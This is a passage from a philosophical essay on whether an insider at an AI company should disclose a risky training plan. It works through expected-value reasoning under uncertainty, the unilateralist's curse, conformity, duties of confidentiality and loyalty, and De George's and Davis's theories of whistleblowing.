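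Greaves thinks that expected value avoids the problem in cases like the old lady's. Helping her might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is just as plausible that walking past would. If the two possibilities are equally probable, they cancel out when we compare expected values, even though the actual effects may be enormous. The researcher can therefore ignore the chance that her letter delays a van.

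This reply depends on a principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probability to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejected the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. For example, the chance that an unseen book is red might be 1/2, because the book is either red or not, or 1/10, because there are ten possible colours. Greaves concludes that the principle needs restrictions, but that some restricted version must be true, since people rely on one whenever they trust the results of a medical trial. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently but argues that practical reasoning requires it. These arguments for the principle seem enough to justify dismissing the van.

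The same reply doesn't work when there are specific reasons on both sides. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which may affect the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, but they aren't symmetrical, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

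Most of the researcher's worries are of this kind. A public warning might help legislators pass a useful law. It might also slow down a fairly careful company and let a reckless competitor overtake it, or make executives stop putting their doubts in writing. These possibilities rest on different evidence about politics, competition and workplace behavior, so assuming that they cancel out would be a guess. Lewis (2023) notes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that such unknown consequences are likely to matter more than the ones we can assess.

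*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If so, the researcher can't be sure even about the van. But the same reasons should still trouble her most, because she has some evidence for them but can't weigh them.

### Best guesses, discounting and ranges

One response is that the researcher should use her best guess for each probability and act on the result. She has to do something, and her decision is just as uncertain if she refuses to write down a number. Mogensen calls this kind of answer the "Naïve Response" and thinks it badly underestimates our ignorance. Forecasters have made precise predictions about geopolitics, but *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that their record leaves it unclear how precise our probabilities should be, especially in unfamiliar fields. A best guess seems good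 enough when one option is far ahead, but it is a poor basis for an irreversible act that comes out only 2 points ahead on a scale of 100.

She might instead give less weight to effects in the distant future. Economists often discount later benefits simply because they come later, though most philosophers oppose this. At 3% a year, a benefit in 200 years counts for about 0.3% of its full value, but a benefit in five years still counts for about 86%. Discounting would therefore nearly eliminate far-future effects, which she could mostly ignore anyway. It would do little to simplify the effects that confuse her, the competitor's response and the new law, because they would come within a few years.

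A more promising response is to use a range of probabilities, or several sets of them, one for each reasonable view of the evidence. Suppose there are three reasonable views of her company. On all of them, disclosure has a 20% chance of causing safety staff to lose their access, and another memo has a 5% chance. The chance of a correction differs between the views. The table lists these chances, each followed by the expected value.

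| Option | The company is hard to persuade | The company is easier to persuade | Only outside pressure works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another memo | 4% chance: +2 | 5% chance: +3 | 1% chance: −1 |
| Disclosure | 5% chance: −3 | 10% chance: +2 | 10% chance: +2 |

If she could rule out the view that only outside pressure works, the memo would be better than both silence and disclosure under every remaining view. She could then choose it without knowing the probabilities precisely.

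If she can't rule it out, her choice depends on which rule she uses. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen finds plausible, an option is permissible unless some single alternative is better on every view. No option in the table beats another on all three views, so she may choose any of them, including silence. Mogensen also describes a stricter rule, on which an option is permissible only if it is best on at least one view. Silence is not best on any view, so this rule forbids it, but it permits the memo and the disclosure. The stricter rule seems better here, because whichever view is right, some other option is better than silence.

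Greaves considers a rule on which an option is permissible only if no alternative beats it on any view. On these figures, everything the researcher could do would be wrong, so the rule doesn't help her choose. Greaves is more attracted to the idea that it can be indeterminate whether an option is permissible. This fits how such decisions feel, but it doesn't help the researcher choose either.

An act might also deserve some credit for being better on nearly all reasonable views. A discussion under *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* includes this suggestion, along with doubt that maximality is the only plausible rule. But the count depends on how finely the views are divided. If someone splits "only outside pressure works" into four slightly different theories, disclosure goes from looking best on one view out of three to looking best on four out of six, even though there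 is no new evidence.

Another approach is to ask what kind of act usually goes well. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, argues that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have reason to adopt strategies based on them. For an insider, these plausibly include checking the facts with the engineer responsible, keeping dated records, and telling someone who can verify the danger before telling everyone. These steps take little effort, are mostly reversible, and help on many different views of the company. They are a good place to start, but there are too few AI cases to show which patterns work. Managers could also use each polite request to delay the insider until the run begins, so taking only reversible steps can still lead to an irreversible result.

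### Does uncertainty favour silence?

An insider who finds all this bewildering may conclude that she should do nothing. Greaves describes a similar response among people considering giving much of their income to charity. Many hold back because they want to be more confident before taking a step that feels bold, even though they don't believe that keeping the money will have better consequences.

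But silence also has unforeseeable consequences. If the researcher says nothing, the run goes ahead, the company may adopt the new method for every later model, and competitors may copy it. She gave silence a value of 0 only as a baseline for comparing the other options. If she can't tell whether disclosure is better than silence, she also can't conclude that silence is better.

Greaves also points out that everyday decisions have the same structure. When people choose a degree course or decide whether to have children, they have good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, but most still manage to decide. Someone who could never decide in such cases would seem unwell rather than admirably cautious.

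So cluelessness alone gives the researcher no reason to keep quiet. She may have other reasons, such as her promise of confidentiality or the chance of learning more next week, and these could decide the matter if she can't tell which option has the better consequences. A deontologist can't ignore consequences altogether, though. MacAskill (2014) argues, in discussing career choice, that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration, so uncertainty about consequences is to some extent a problem for every moral theory.

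### A small chance of preventing extinction

Some insiders think these detailed calculations are unnecessary because everyone's life is at stake. With about eight billion people alive, a leak that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and many more if future generations count. Compared with that, a broken contract or a ruined career looks trivial, and so does almost anything else, including stealing the model or sabotaging a data centre.

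One way to resist this is to ignore very small probabilities. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. However unlikely the promise is, he can always make the reward large enough to outweigh the doubt, yet it seems foolish to pay him. But if a thousand insiders could each lower the risk by one in a million, and all followed the rule of ignoring small probabilities, together they would pass up a reduction of one in a thousand, or eight million lives in expectation. The researcher also has more evidence than the stranger's victim, because she has read a real plan.

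A better objection is that high stakes make mistakes worse too. If the correction in the invented example prevents extinction and the loss of access makes extinction more likely, both values might be a million times larger, at 100 million and −40 million. Disclosure is still worse than silence when p is 0.05 and q is 0.20, now by 3 million. The leak could also raise the risk of extinction, for instance by giving a reckless competitor the method, so the researcher would need to know that it lowers the risk by more than it raises it. Nobody can measure a difference of one in a million between those two effects.

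Even when the sign of the expected effect is clear, high stakes favour whichever act lowers the risk most, which might be a well-timed memo rather than something drastic. Higher stakes also increase the expected benefit relative to things that don't grow with them, such as the insider's salary or her promise to her manager. A consequentialist has to let a large enough expected benefit override the promise, while many deontologists would first require more than a one-in-a-million chance of achieving that benefit.

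People the researcher disagrees with could use the same argument. An executive might expect rivals to be less careful, as Coxon said people at Anthropic did. He could then hide a failed safety test to keep his company ahead, and defend the lie by pointing to the same eight billion people. If the researcher would reject his defence, she should have better evidence than he has before she relies on it herself.

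Motivated reasoning makes this worse, because an insider can usually reach the answer she wants by slightly changing a few estimates. If she has valuable shares, she may overestimate how much good she does by staying. If she is angry with her managers, or likes the idea of being the person who saved the world, she may overestimate what a leak would achieve. In the invented example, raising p from 7% to 9% changes the answer, and she could easily do that without noticing.

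The researcher could write down her estimates before she decides, along with what would change them, and show them to a colleague who opposes the disclosure. If he puts p at 6% and she puts it at 10%, neither may be able to show that the other is wrong. In that case, she shouldn't rely on her 10% alone to justify an act she can't undo.

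## Does acting on private judgement produce too many mistaken acts?

Suppose ten people at the company, including the researcher, have read the training plan, and any of them could send it to a newspaper. Suppose also that a leak would do more harm than good, because competitors would copy the method. All ten are sensible and mean well, and each has only a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a leak would help.

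If ten people are each 90% reliable, judge independently and act on their judgement, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So there is a 65% chance that at least one of them mistakenly leaks the plan. With 20 such people, the chance of a leak is about 88%.

When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the act will happen too often if each relies only on her own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Plenty of other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

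Good motives don't remove the curse, because it comes from who ends up acting. The average of the ten insiders' estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the person who leaks is the one with the most favourable view of leaking. That view is likely to be too favourable even if nobody in the group is biased. Economists call a similar problem the winner's curse, where the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

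The argument assumes that all ten want what is best for everyone, that their errors are independent, that one act is enough, and that its value doesn't depend on who does it. The last two assumptions fit some acts better than others. One leak is enough to expose a company's secret method, and it hardly matters who leaks it. But a public warning can carry more weight with more people behind it, as Jacob Coxon's did when two senior colleagues backed parts of it. So the curse is a bigger worry for an insider who wants to publish a technical document than for one who wants to resign and say why.

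### How sure should the researcher be?

In the example, each insider is either right or wrong, but Bostrom and colleagues' own model also accounts for how good or bad the act is. Each of N people forms an estimate equal to the act's true value, V, plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one person thinks a harmful act is worthwhile is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

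If V is −1, a person makes this mistake only when her error is above +1, which is about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. If the act is twice as harmful, the chance with ten people is still 21%.

People who understand this should set a higher threshold for acting. Suppose that, before anyone sees the evidence, acts are equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, and their true values are spread around 0 as widely as people's errors in estimating them. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above 0. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. So if the researcher estimates the value of a leak at 0.8, she should go ahead if one colleague also has the plan, but not if three do.

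The threshold rises because her choice matters only if nobody else leaks the plan. She should therefore estimate the value of a leak *assuming that everyone else who could leak the plan has decided not to*. If their judgement is as good as hers, their restraint is evidence that she has overestimated that value.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, works through a simpler version. Suppose there are three insiders, a leak is equally likely to be good or bad, and each insider has evidence that is right 75% of the time. The researcher's evidence favours leaking, so on that evidence alone she would be 75% confident that the leak is good. If the other two have evidence against it, one piece cancels hers and the other lowers her confidence to 25%, so she should keep quiet.

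However, if all three reason like this, they will keep quiet whatever their evidence. She then learns nothing from their silence, so she goes back to trusting her own evidence. Insiders can avoid this circularity if each one who favours leaking does so only with a certain probability. With 15 insiders, the right probability is about 15% each.

Nobody is likely to draw lots over whether to leak a document, but the example shows how much the insiders lose by not conferring. These are the error rates for 15 people with evidence that is 75% accurate:

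| Rule | A harmful leak happens | A beneficial leak doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows her own evidence | 99% | Almost never |
| Those in favour each leak with 15% probability | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Most people don't seem to make the adjustment unprompted. In a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, people bid for an item whose value only the seller knew. They bid 3.78 on average when a fully rational buyer would have bid about 3.00, according to a table in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026). In a version that encouraged buyers to bid too little, they bid 0.74 on average instead of about 1.00. When the design encouraged neither error, they bid almost exactly the right amount, so they could calculate a bid but overlooked what they could infer from the seller's willingness to sell.

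Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments on decisions that any one member of a group can impose on the rest. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a student simulation of one of these experiments, uses a formula fitted to their data. In the simulation, people want to be about 76% confident before they act in a group of three and about 77% in a group of 40, while the best threshold rises from about 75% to 96%. These figures are one student's approximations of other people's results, so they are only a rough guide. Firms bidding in federal auctions have done much better, according to research that the LessWrong essay cites, but they bid often and can learn from mistakes, whereas few insiders leak a training plan more than once.

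### What conformity would require of an insider

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, until the group can expect to act neither too often nor too rarely. The principle also covers people who can each block an action. If any one of five safety managers could veto a launch, the most pessimistic of them would decide, and the company would cancel too many harmless launches.

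The most obvious way to conform is to share evidence and talk it over. The researcher can discuss the plan with the other nine readers without breaking a confidence, since they have already seen it. But she may learn most from someone who hasn't seen it, such as an academic who has studied the method for years, and she can't show him the plan without making an unauthorised disclosure. Even talking to the nine would reveal that she is considering a leak, and one of them might report her, or the company might cut off her access.

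Joshua Achiam made a related point in June 2024 when he criticised the "Right to Warn" letter. He wrote that safety work at OpenAI required that colleagues "know we will keep their confidences", and he called the letter a "massive crack" in that trust. TIME replied that his argument depends partly on the company's leaders behaving responsibly. Both have a point, because people won't speak freely if a colleague might go to the press or a manager might punish them.

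Alternatively, the researcher can adjust her own judgement, as in the threshold model. She can do this without telling anyone, so it breaks no promise. But the right adjustment depends on how many people could leak the plan, and she may not know whether that is three or thirty. It also depends on how good their evidence is compared with hers.

Finally, she can keep her belief and let the group or a rule decide what she does. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Their deliberately silly example is a rule that only the tallest person may act, which would lift the curse because tall people are no more likely than anyone else to overestimate the value of a leak.

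They also suggest more sensible rules. People could follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote and stick to the result. If a vote is impossible, each person could imagine one and act only if she thinks most voters would approve. Groups have sometimes made decisions together in practice. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines.

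A real vote on whether to leak the training plan would be hard to hold, since organising one might get the researcher dismissed. Deferring to a rule is easier, but the most obvious rule is her confidentiality agreement, which the company wrote and which requires her to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues accept that following existing rules may mean deferring to a biased procedure. California's SB 53 seems a better rule to defer to, because legislators at least had to consider the public as well as the company. Under it, she would go to the Attorney General rather than a newspaper.

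An imagined vote breaks no promise either, but the researcher has to decide who gets a vote. If only the ten people with the plan vote, the result may lean towards silence, because the staff who worried most may have resigned or turned the job down. Bostrom and colleagues raise this kind of problem and suggest that perhaps everyone affected should have a vote, but most of those people know nothing about the plan. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas suggested imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. The researcher could try this, but she would probably imagine them agreeing with her.

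### Does history support conformity?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. People who defied their contemporaries seem to have produced a lot of progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most of the other people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them.

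Other cases are less clear. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this triggered the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember. They also suggest that other forces, such as deference to authority, may have made people too reluctant to act alone, in which case the curse would have helped to correct this. The 2013 draft adds that humanity may just have been lucky with its rebels. It points out that the right response depends on the explanation. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If deference to authority is still strong, lifting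 the curse could make things worse by removing something that offsets that deference.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, holds that the forces against acting alone are as strong as ever. They include loyalty, instinctive conformity, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things. Its heroes include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm. The essay recommends arguing about the specific harm an act might do instead of appealing to a general rule against acting alone.

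A list of heroes proves little, since someone could make an equally long list of Austins. A commenter on the essay argued more convincingly that many of Ellsberg's peers had taken part in the conduct that the papers revealed, so the model is probably wrong to assume that they were judging a leak purely by the common good. Similarly, an AI company's staff may hold shares that would lose value after a scandal, which would make their opposition to a disclosure weaker evidence that it would do harm.

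The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for more caution, but says well-meaning leakers are at most a small part of the danger from it. A secret way of making AI models more capable seems fairly close to weapons technology in this respect.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse but thinks institutions usually keep it under control. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI belongs to all three groups.

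His drug example helps to distinguish the researcher's options. She should need much stronger evidence to publish the method than to report the plan to the Attorney General, because an official can check her claim and drop it if she is wrong, whereas nobody gets a chance to correct her mistake if she publishes.

### Shared evidence

The 65% figure assumes that the ten insiders make mistakes independently. Suppose instead they have all read the same summary of the plan and will reach the same conclusion from it. If the summary has a 10% chance of misleading them, the chance of a mistaken leak is 10%. If five of them rely on one summary and five on another, the chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

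Shared evidence also gives the researcher less reason to defer to her colleagues. If nine of them disagree with her after reading the same summary, their disagreement counts as closer to one contrary opinion than nine. If she has read the full plan and they haven't, even that one may not count for much. But she also can't take comfort from colleagues who agree with her based on the same evidence she has.

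Deference is vulnerable to this problem and can also cause it. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) uses case studies and a model of how beliefs spread through scientific communities to argue that the tendency to conform sometimes makes a group's beliefs worse. If everyone at the company waits to see what the others think, the one person who noticed that a page on monitoring was missing may decide she was mistaken. So she should share her evidence before she adjusts her conclusion.

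### Fear and silence

The original example also assumed that everyone who favours a leak will act. Suppose instead that only one in 20 of them dares to. If a disclosure would do good and each of the ten insiders has a 90% chance of realising this, each has a 4.5% chance of disclosing, and the chance that anybody does is about 37%. The same fear would also bring a benefit, by reducing the chance of a harmful leak from 65% to 5%. But if staff are this frightened, following the principle of conformity as well would make useful disclosures even rarer.

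*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises the similar possibility that people already conform by instinct about as much as Bostrom recommends. If so, someone who adopts the principle deliberately will correct for the same problem twice.

Some experimental evidence suggests that extra insiders can make disclosure less likely. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019), one player divided a pot of money among others, only some of whom knew its size. An insider could tell the rest at some cost to herself. When the pot was large, only a wish to help others could explain doing so. About 60% of insiders spoke up when nobody else could, but only 20% did when another insider could have spoken instead. If two insiders each have a 20% chance of speaking up and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 36%, so the outsiders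 would have been better off with only one insider.

There was no such drop when insiders stood to gain from telling the truth. This suggests that people who act only for the common good, the kind Bostrom and colleagues have in mind, are the most likely to leave the job to somebody else. But Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2019), in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, found that although people gave less money when others could also give, the recipient ended up with more in total. Each gift adds to the total, though, while a second copy of the same warning may add very little. The players in these experiments also couldn't be fired, so real insiders may be more timid.

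Fear also makes silence harder to interpret. Suppose the researcher thinks each colleague is equally likely to favour or oppose a report. If 80% of those in favour would speak up, one colleague's silence raises the chance that he is opposed from 50% to about 83%. If only 5% would speak up, his silence raises that chance to about 51%, so she learns almost nothing from it.

AI companies have given their staff plenty of other reasons to keep quiet. In complaints made in July 2024, insiders alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports. Transformer adds that the company's whistleblowing channels run through its own legal team. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes a survey in which most insiders at leading AI developers did not know whether their company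 had an internal whistleblowing policy, so some of them may be silent because they don't know whom to tell.

Silence under OpenAI's old exit agreements did not mean approval. The agreements had bound over 500 former employees, according to a LessWrong post cited by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Those who signed had equity to lose, so Daniel Kokotajlo would have been wrong to count their signatures as votes that the terms were acceptable. Similarly, many of the employees who signed the joint statement of July 2026 had probably been worried for some time before signing became fairly safe.

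So the researcher should ask her colleagues what they think rather than infer it from what they have done. If three of them have read the plan and tell her privately that a leak would be a mistake, she should take that seriously, but she should adjust her view very little if they have said nothing.

### Who is the unilateralist when the company imposes the risk?

Like a researcher who acts alone, a company that trains a dangerous model acts on its own judgement in a way that affects everyone else. Suppose five companies could each use the new method, and using it would be harmful overall. If each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Armstrong said in 2016 that large technology companies should take the curse into account before releasing innovations that governments can't easily regulate afterwards.

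Company leaders acknowledge that the stakes are high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. It also reports that Elon Musk takes part in the AI race because he believes it would happen without him. Musk may be right, but if every company reasons this way, the race will continue even if they would all prefer it to stop.

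The curse arises even when everyone is trying to do good, and companies also have other motives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner keeps the prize but a disaster ruins everyone. A company suffers from the disaster whichever competitor causes it, so holding back offers it little protection. Companies in the model therefore sometimes deploy the technology when this is bad for society, and a greater risk of catastrophe worsens the mismatch between their interests and society's. If real companies face anything like these incentives, their decision to deploy is poor evidence that deployment is safe.

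An executive could reply that a company's judgement is not one person's private opinion. Dozens of people may have reviewed the training plan, including some who know more about it than the researcher does, and that is a good reason for her to listen to them. But they work for the same employer, have often read the same documents and may all gain if the run succeeds, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among dozens of independent judges. They also represent almost none of the people who would bear the risk.

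So both may be acting unilaterally, the company towards the public and the researcher towards her colleagues. The company's fault doesn't excuse hers, and a leak that gives the method to a reckless competitor would harm the same people the company failed to consult. But some disclosures allow more people to take part in the decision. If she reports the plan to the Attorney General, or describes the danger publicly without revealing the method, the company and its critics can still argue about what should happen next. Sabotaging the run or publishing the method would instead decide part of that question for everyone.

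## What do insiders owe their employer, and when does that duty give way?

Suppose the researcher has consulted her colleagues, and most of them think a report to the Attorney General would do more good than harm. But she has also signed a confidentiality agreement and promised her manager that she would go to the board first. To a deontologist, those promises matter even if breaking them would have no bad effects.

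Many people feel that whistleblowing needs to be justified. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) asks whether it is at least "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that there is a real moral objection to it that other considerations may outweigh. The usual objections are that it breaks a promise and that it is disloyal. But as The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* points out, an insider who keeps quiet may breach a natural duty not to harm others.

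A duty can give way because it never covered the case, because it has lapsed, or because something more important outweighs it. The reason affects what an insider owes afterwards. If the researcher breaks a promise that still bound her, she owes her manager an apology or at least an explanation, even if she was right to break it, but she owes neither if the promise had already lapsed.

### Confidentiality, honesty and role

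The company showed the researcher its training plan only because she had agreed to keep its secrets, and it relied on her word. That is a good reason for her to keep the technical method secret, even if she comes to dislike the company.

A contract between two parties can't cancel what either of them owes to somebody else. If a chemical works is leaking into a town's water, an engineer's contract with her employer can't remove her duty to warn the town. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recounts how Christopher Wylie revealed that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. He risked being sued for breaking non-disclosure agreements that the people in those profiles had never agreed to.

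The researcher's case is less clear than the leak, because her managers can reply that the public has no right to hear every worry an employee has about a lawful project. Her documents also explain how the method works as well as showing that the company will find it harder to monitor its next model. The agreement seems to bind her fully on the method but much less on the monitoring problem.

The researcher's duties to her colleagues, including honesty, don't depend on her contract, and a grievance against the company doesn't release her from them. Suppose an engineer tells her over lunch that he also doubts the monitoring plan. If she gives his words to a reporter, he may lose his job, and nothing the company has done makes that fair to him. She would also deceive him by secretly doing her work badly.

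A role creates duties because other people rely on the person who holds it when they make plans. A researcher's team expects her to run her assigned tests and report the results accurately. But a role can also give someone a reason to speak up. A safety researcher who notices a danger and says nothing is doing her job badly, and the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a duty to its mission rather than to its chief executive.

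In the 1980s the philosopher Ronald Duska argued that nobody owes loyalty to a company, because loyalty belongs to relationships in which people make sacrifices for each other without expecting a reward, and a company exists to make money. AI companies that recruit people to a cause complicate this argument a little, since some staff have turned down better pay to join. But their loyalty is then to the cause and to each other, and it could lead them to oppose the company as easily as to defend it.

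These duties also compete with others unrelated to the employer. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a set of teaching materials about Goodearl, a supervisor at Hughes Aircraft, lists what she owed to her employer, her colleagues, her subordinates, the public and her family. Family is easy to forget in a debate about the survival of humanity, but if the researcher's salary pays for her father's care, she has a duty to him too.

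### If the company abandons its mission

Suppose that when the company hired the researcher, it told her it would never train a model it couldn't monitor, and it has since dropped that commitment. Whether her promises to the company still bind her depends on how they were connected to that commitment.

A company that never meant to keep its safety policy has a much weaker claim on the researcher's silence than one that meant to keep it and later changed its mind. Similarly, a woman who promises to help a friend move house because she thinks he is moving to her street still has to help if he later chooses another street, because her reason for promising was not a condition of the promise. But she can refuse if he lied about the street to get her help.

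When a company changes its goal, even in good faith, some of an employee's duties end. She agreed to work towards the original goal, so she doesn't owe the company her effort towards a different one, and she can resign with a clear conscience. But she accepted the company's earlier secrets on the understanding that she would keep them, and the new policy doesn't make it fair to publish them.

It is also hard to show that a company has abandoned its mission. Elon Musk accused OpenAI of doing so, but the jury found that he had sued too late, which left the accusation unresolved. Jacob Coxon said his Anthropic colleagues were racing because they expected rivals to be less careful. People who race for that reason can sincerely call it part of the mission. An insider who disagrees may be right that the strategy is terrible, but that wouldn't mean the company had broken its promise.

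### If the company obtains silence by pressure

A promise made at gunpoint isn't binding. Companies use milder pressure, and it is harder to say when that is bad enough to void a promise. One plausible test is whether the company threatens to take away something the employee already has a right to.

If a company offers a departing researcher six months' extra pay to keep quiet, she can refuse and be no worse off than if it had offered nothing. But under OpenAI's old exit terms, staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Someone who signed to keep those shares received nothing new in exchange for her silence, so she doesn't seem to owe it to the company.

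The pressure to sign the exit terms invalidates only the promises made in them. Someone who signed them would still owe OpenAI secrecy about its model designs if she had freely agreed to that when she joined. Unequal bargaining power doesn't seem enough to cancel that earlier promise, even though every leading AI company demands a similar agreement and a researcher who refuses may have nowhere to do her work. If it were enough, most leases and employment contracts would have no moral force, which is hard to believe.

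### De George's conditions

The best-known account of whistleblowing comes from the business ethicist Richard De George, who wrote about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. On his view, as Lee quotes it in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, employees of large companies are morally permitted to go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
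2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

Going public becomes obligatory if two more conditions hold:

4. the employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the employee is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
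5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

None of the conditions requires the company to have broken the law, so the researcher's case isn't excluded from the start. But if "will do harm" means what it appears to mean, she can't satisfy the harm condition. Only a small fraction of Pintos ever caught fire, but with so many on the road, Ford could expect that some would. By contrast, the training run will happen once, and even the researcher thinks it will probably go well. *Exercise Resources* words the condition as a "substantial threat" of serious harm, and a 5% chance of a disaster that kills thousands of people could reasonably count as one.

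Under the condition about internal channels, she may not go public yet because the board hasn't heard her. Managers could abuse it by scheduling more meetings until the run begins. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a more sensible version, which requires her to use only as many internal procedures as is reasonable given her own safety and the danger to others.

Once the board has heard her and done nothing, she is permitted to speak. Whether she is *obliged* to do so depends mainly on whether her documents would convince an impartial observer. Experts disagree about the danger, so many reasonable observers would remain unconvinced. She could make a stronger case by claiming only that the company has no working way to monitor the model. An impartial observer might accept that, since it is easier to document than a forecast of disaster.

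She would then have to show that speaking would work, and versions of this condition differ in how much evidence they require. If she thinks disclosure has a 10% chance of prompting a correction, she doesn't have "strong evidence" that it will prevent the harm. She also fails TU Delft's version, which requires good reason to believe that it probably will, at reasonable cost. She might pass the version in *Exercise Resources*, which requires a reasonable chance of success. A 10% chance of preventing thousands of deaths seems like a reason to act, so the stricter versions excuse too many people from speaking.

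The permission is also too generous because none of its three conditions requires the insider to weigh the harm that publication would prevent against the harm it could do. An insider who had gone to the board could publish the whole method, and a reckless competitor could copy it.

### Davis and complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argues that this standard theory conflicts with what people know about whistleblowers and has too many exceptions to ignore. He names three problems.

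The paradox of burden is that the theory treats whistleblowing like the duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond, which people must do because it requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. More than half of those in Beri and Baker's 30 cases suffered retaliation.

The paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers expose a fraud or a lie that isn't about to injure anyone. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they warn about, and usually have little reason to expect to. If so, many of the people the theory was meant to describe would have no obligation under it.

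Davis uses the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch, Boisjoly argued that cold weather could make the boosters' seals fail, but his managers overruled him. After the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven, he testified to the presidential commission on the disaster. By then he couldn't save the crew, so it is hard to say what serious harm his testimony was meant to prevent.

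Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis has misread either the theory or cases like this one. Boisjoly's evidence might have protected future crews, for example, and a false official record is a kind of harm. This reply helps the theory explain *Challenger*, but if every important lie counts as a serious harm, the harm condition excludes very little.

Davis's alternative rests on complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong by contributing to it. He argues that an insider must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She doesn't have to believe that speaking will prevent anything. If Boisjoly had kept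 quiet, he would have helped his employer mislead the commission, which was reason enough for him to testify.

Under this theory, the researcher's case depends on whether the training run is a serious moral wrong. An act can be seriously wrong even if it is lawful or turns out to harm nobody. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving may pass this test, because most people both impose the risk and gain from the roads. The training run probably does not, since the company takes much of the profit and everyone else bears the risk without having agreed to it. Her managers would answer that better medicine and cheaper energy will benefit everyone. So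 whether the run is wrong is nearly as hard to settle as whether it is dangerous.

The requirement that her beliefs be true causes more trouble. If the run is a serious wrong only because the method really is dangerous, she can't find out whether she has a duty until it is too late to fulfil it. It would be better to require only that her beliefs are justified, as the evidence-relative standard does.

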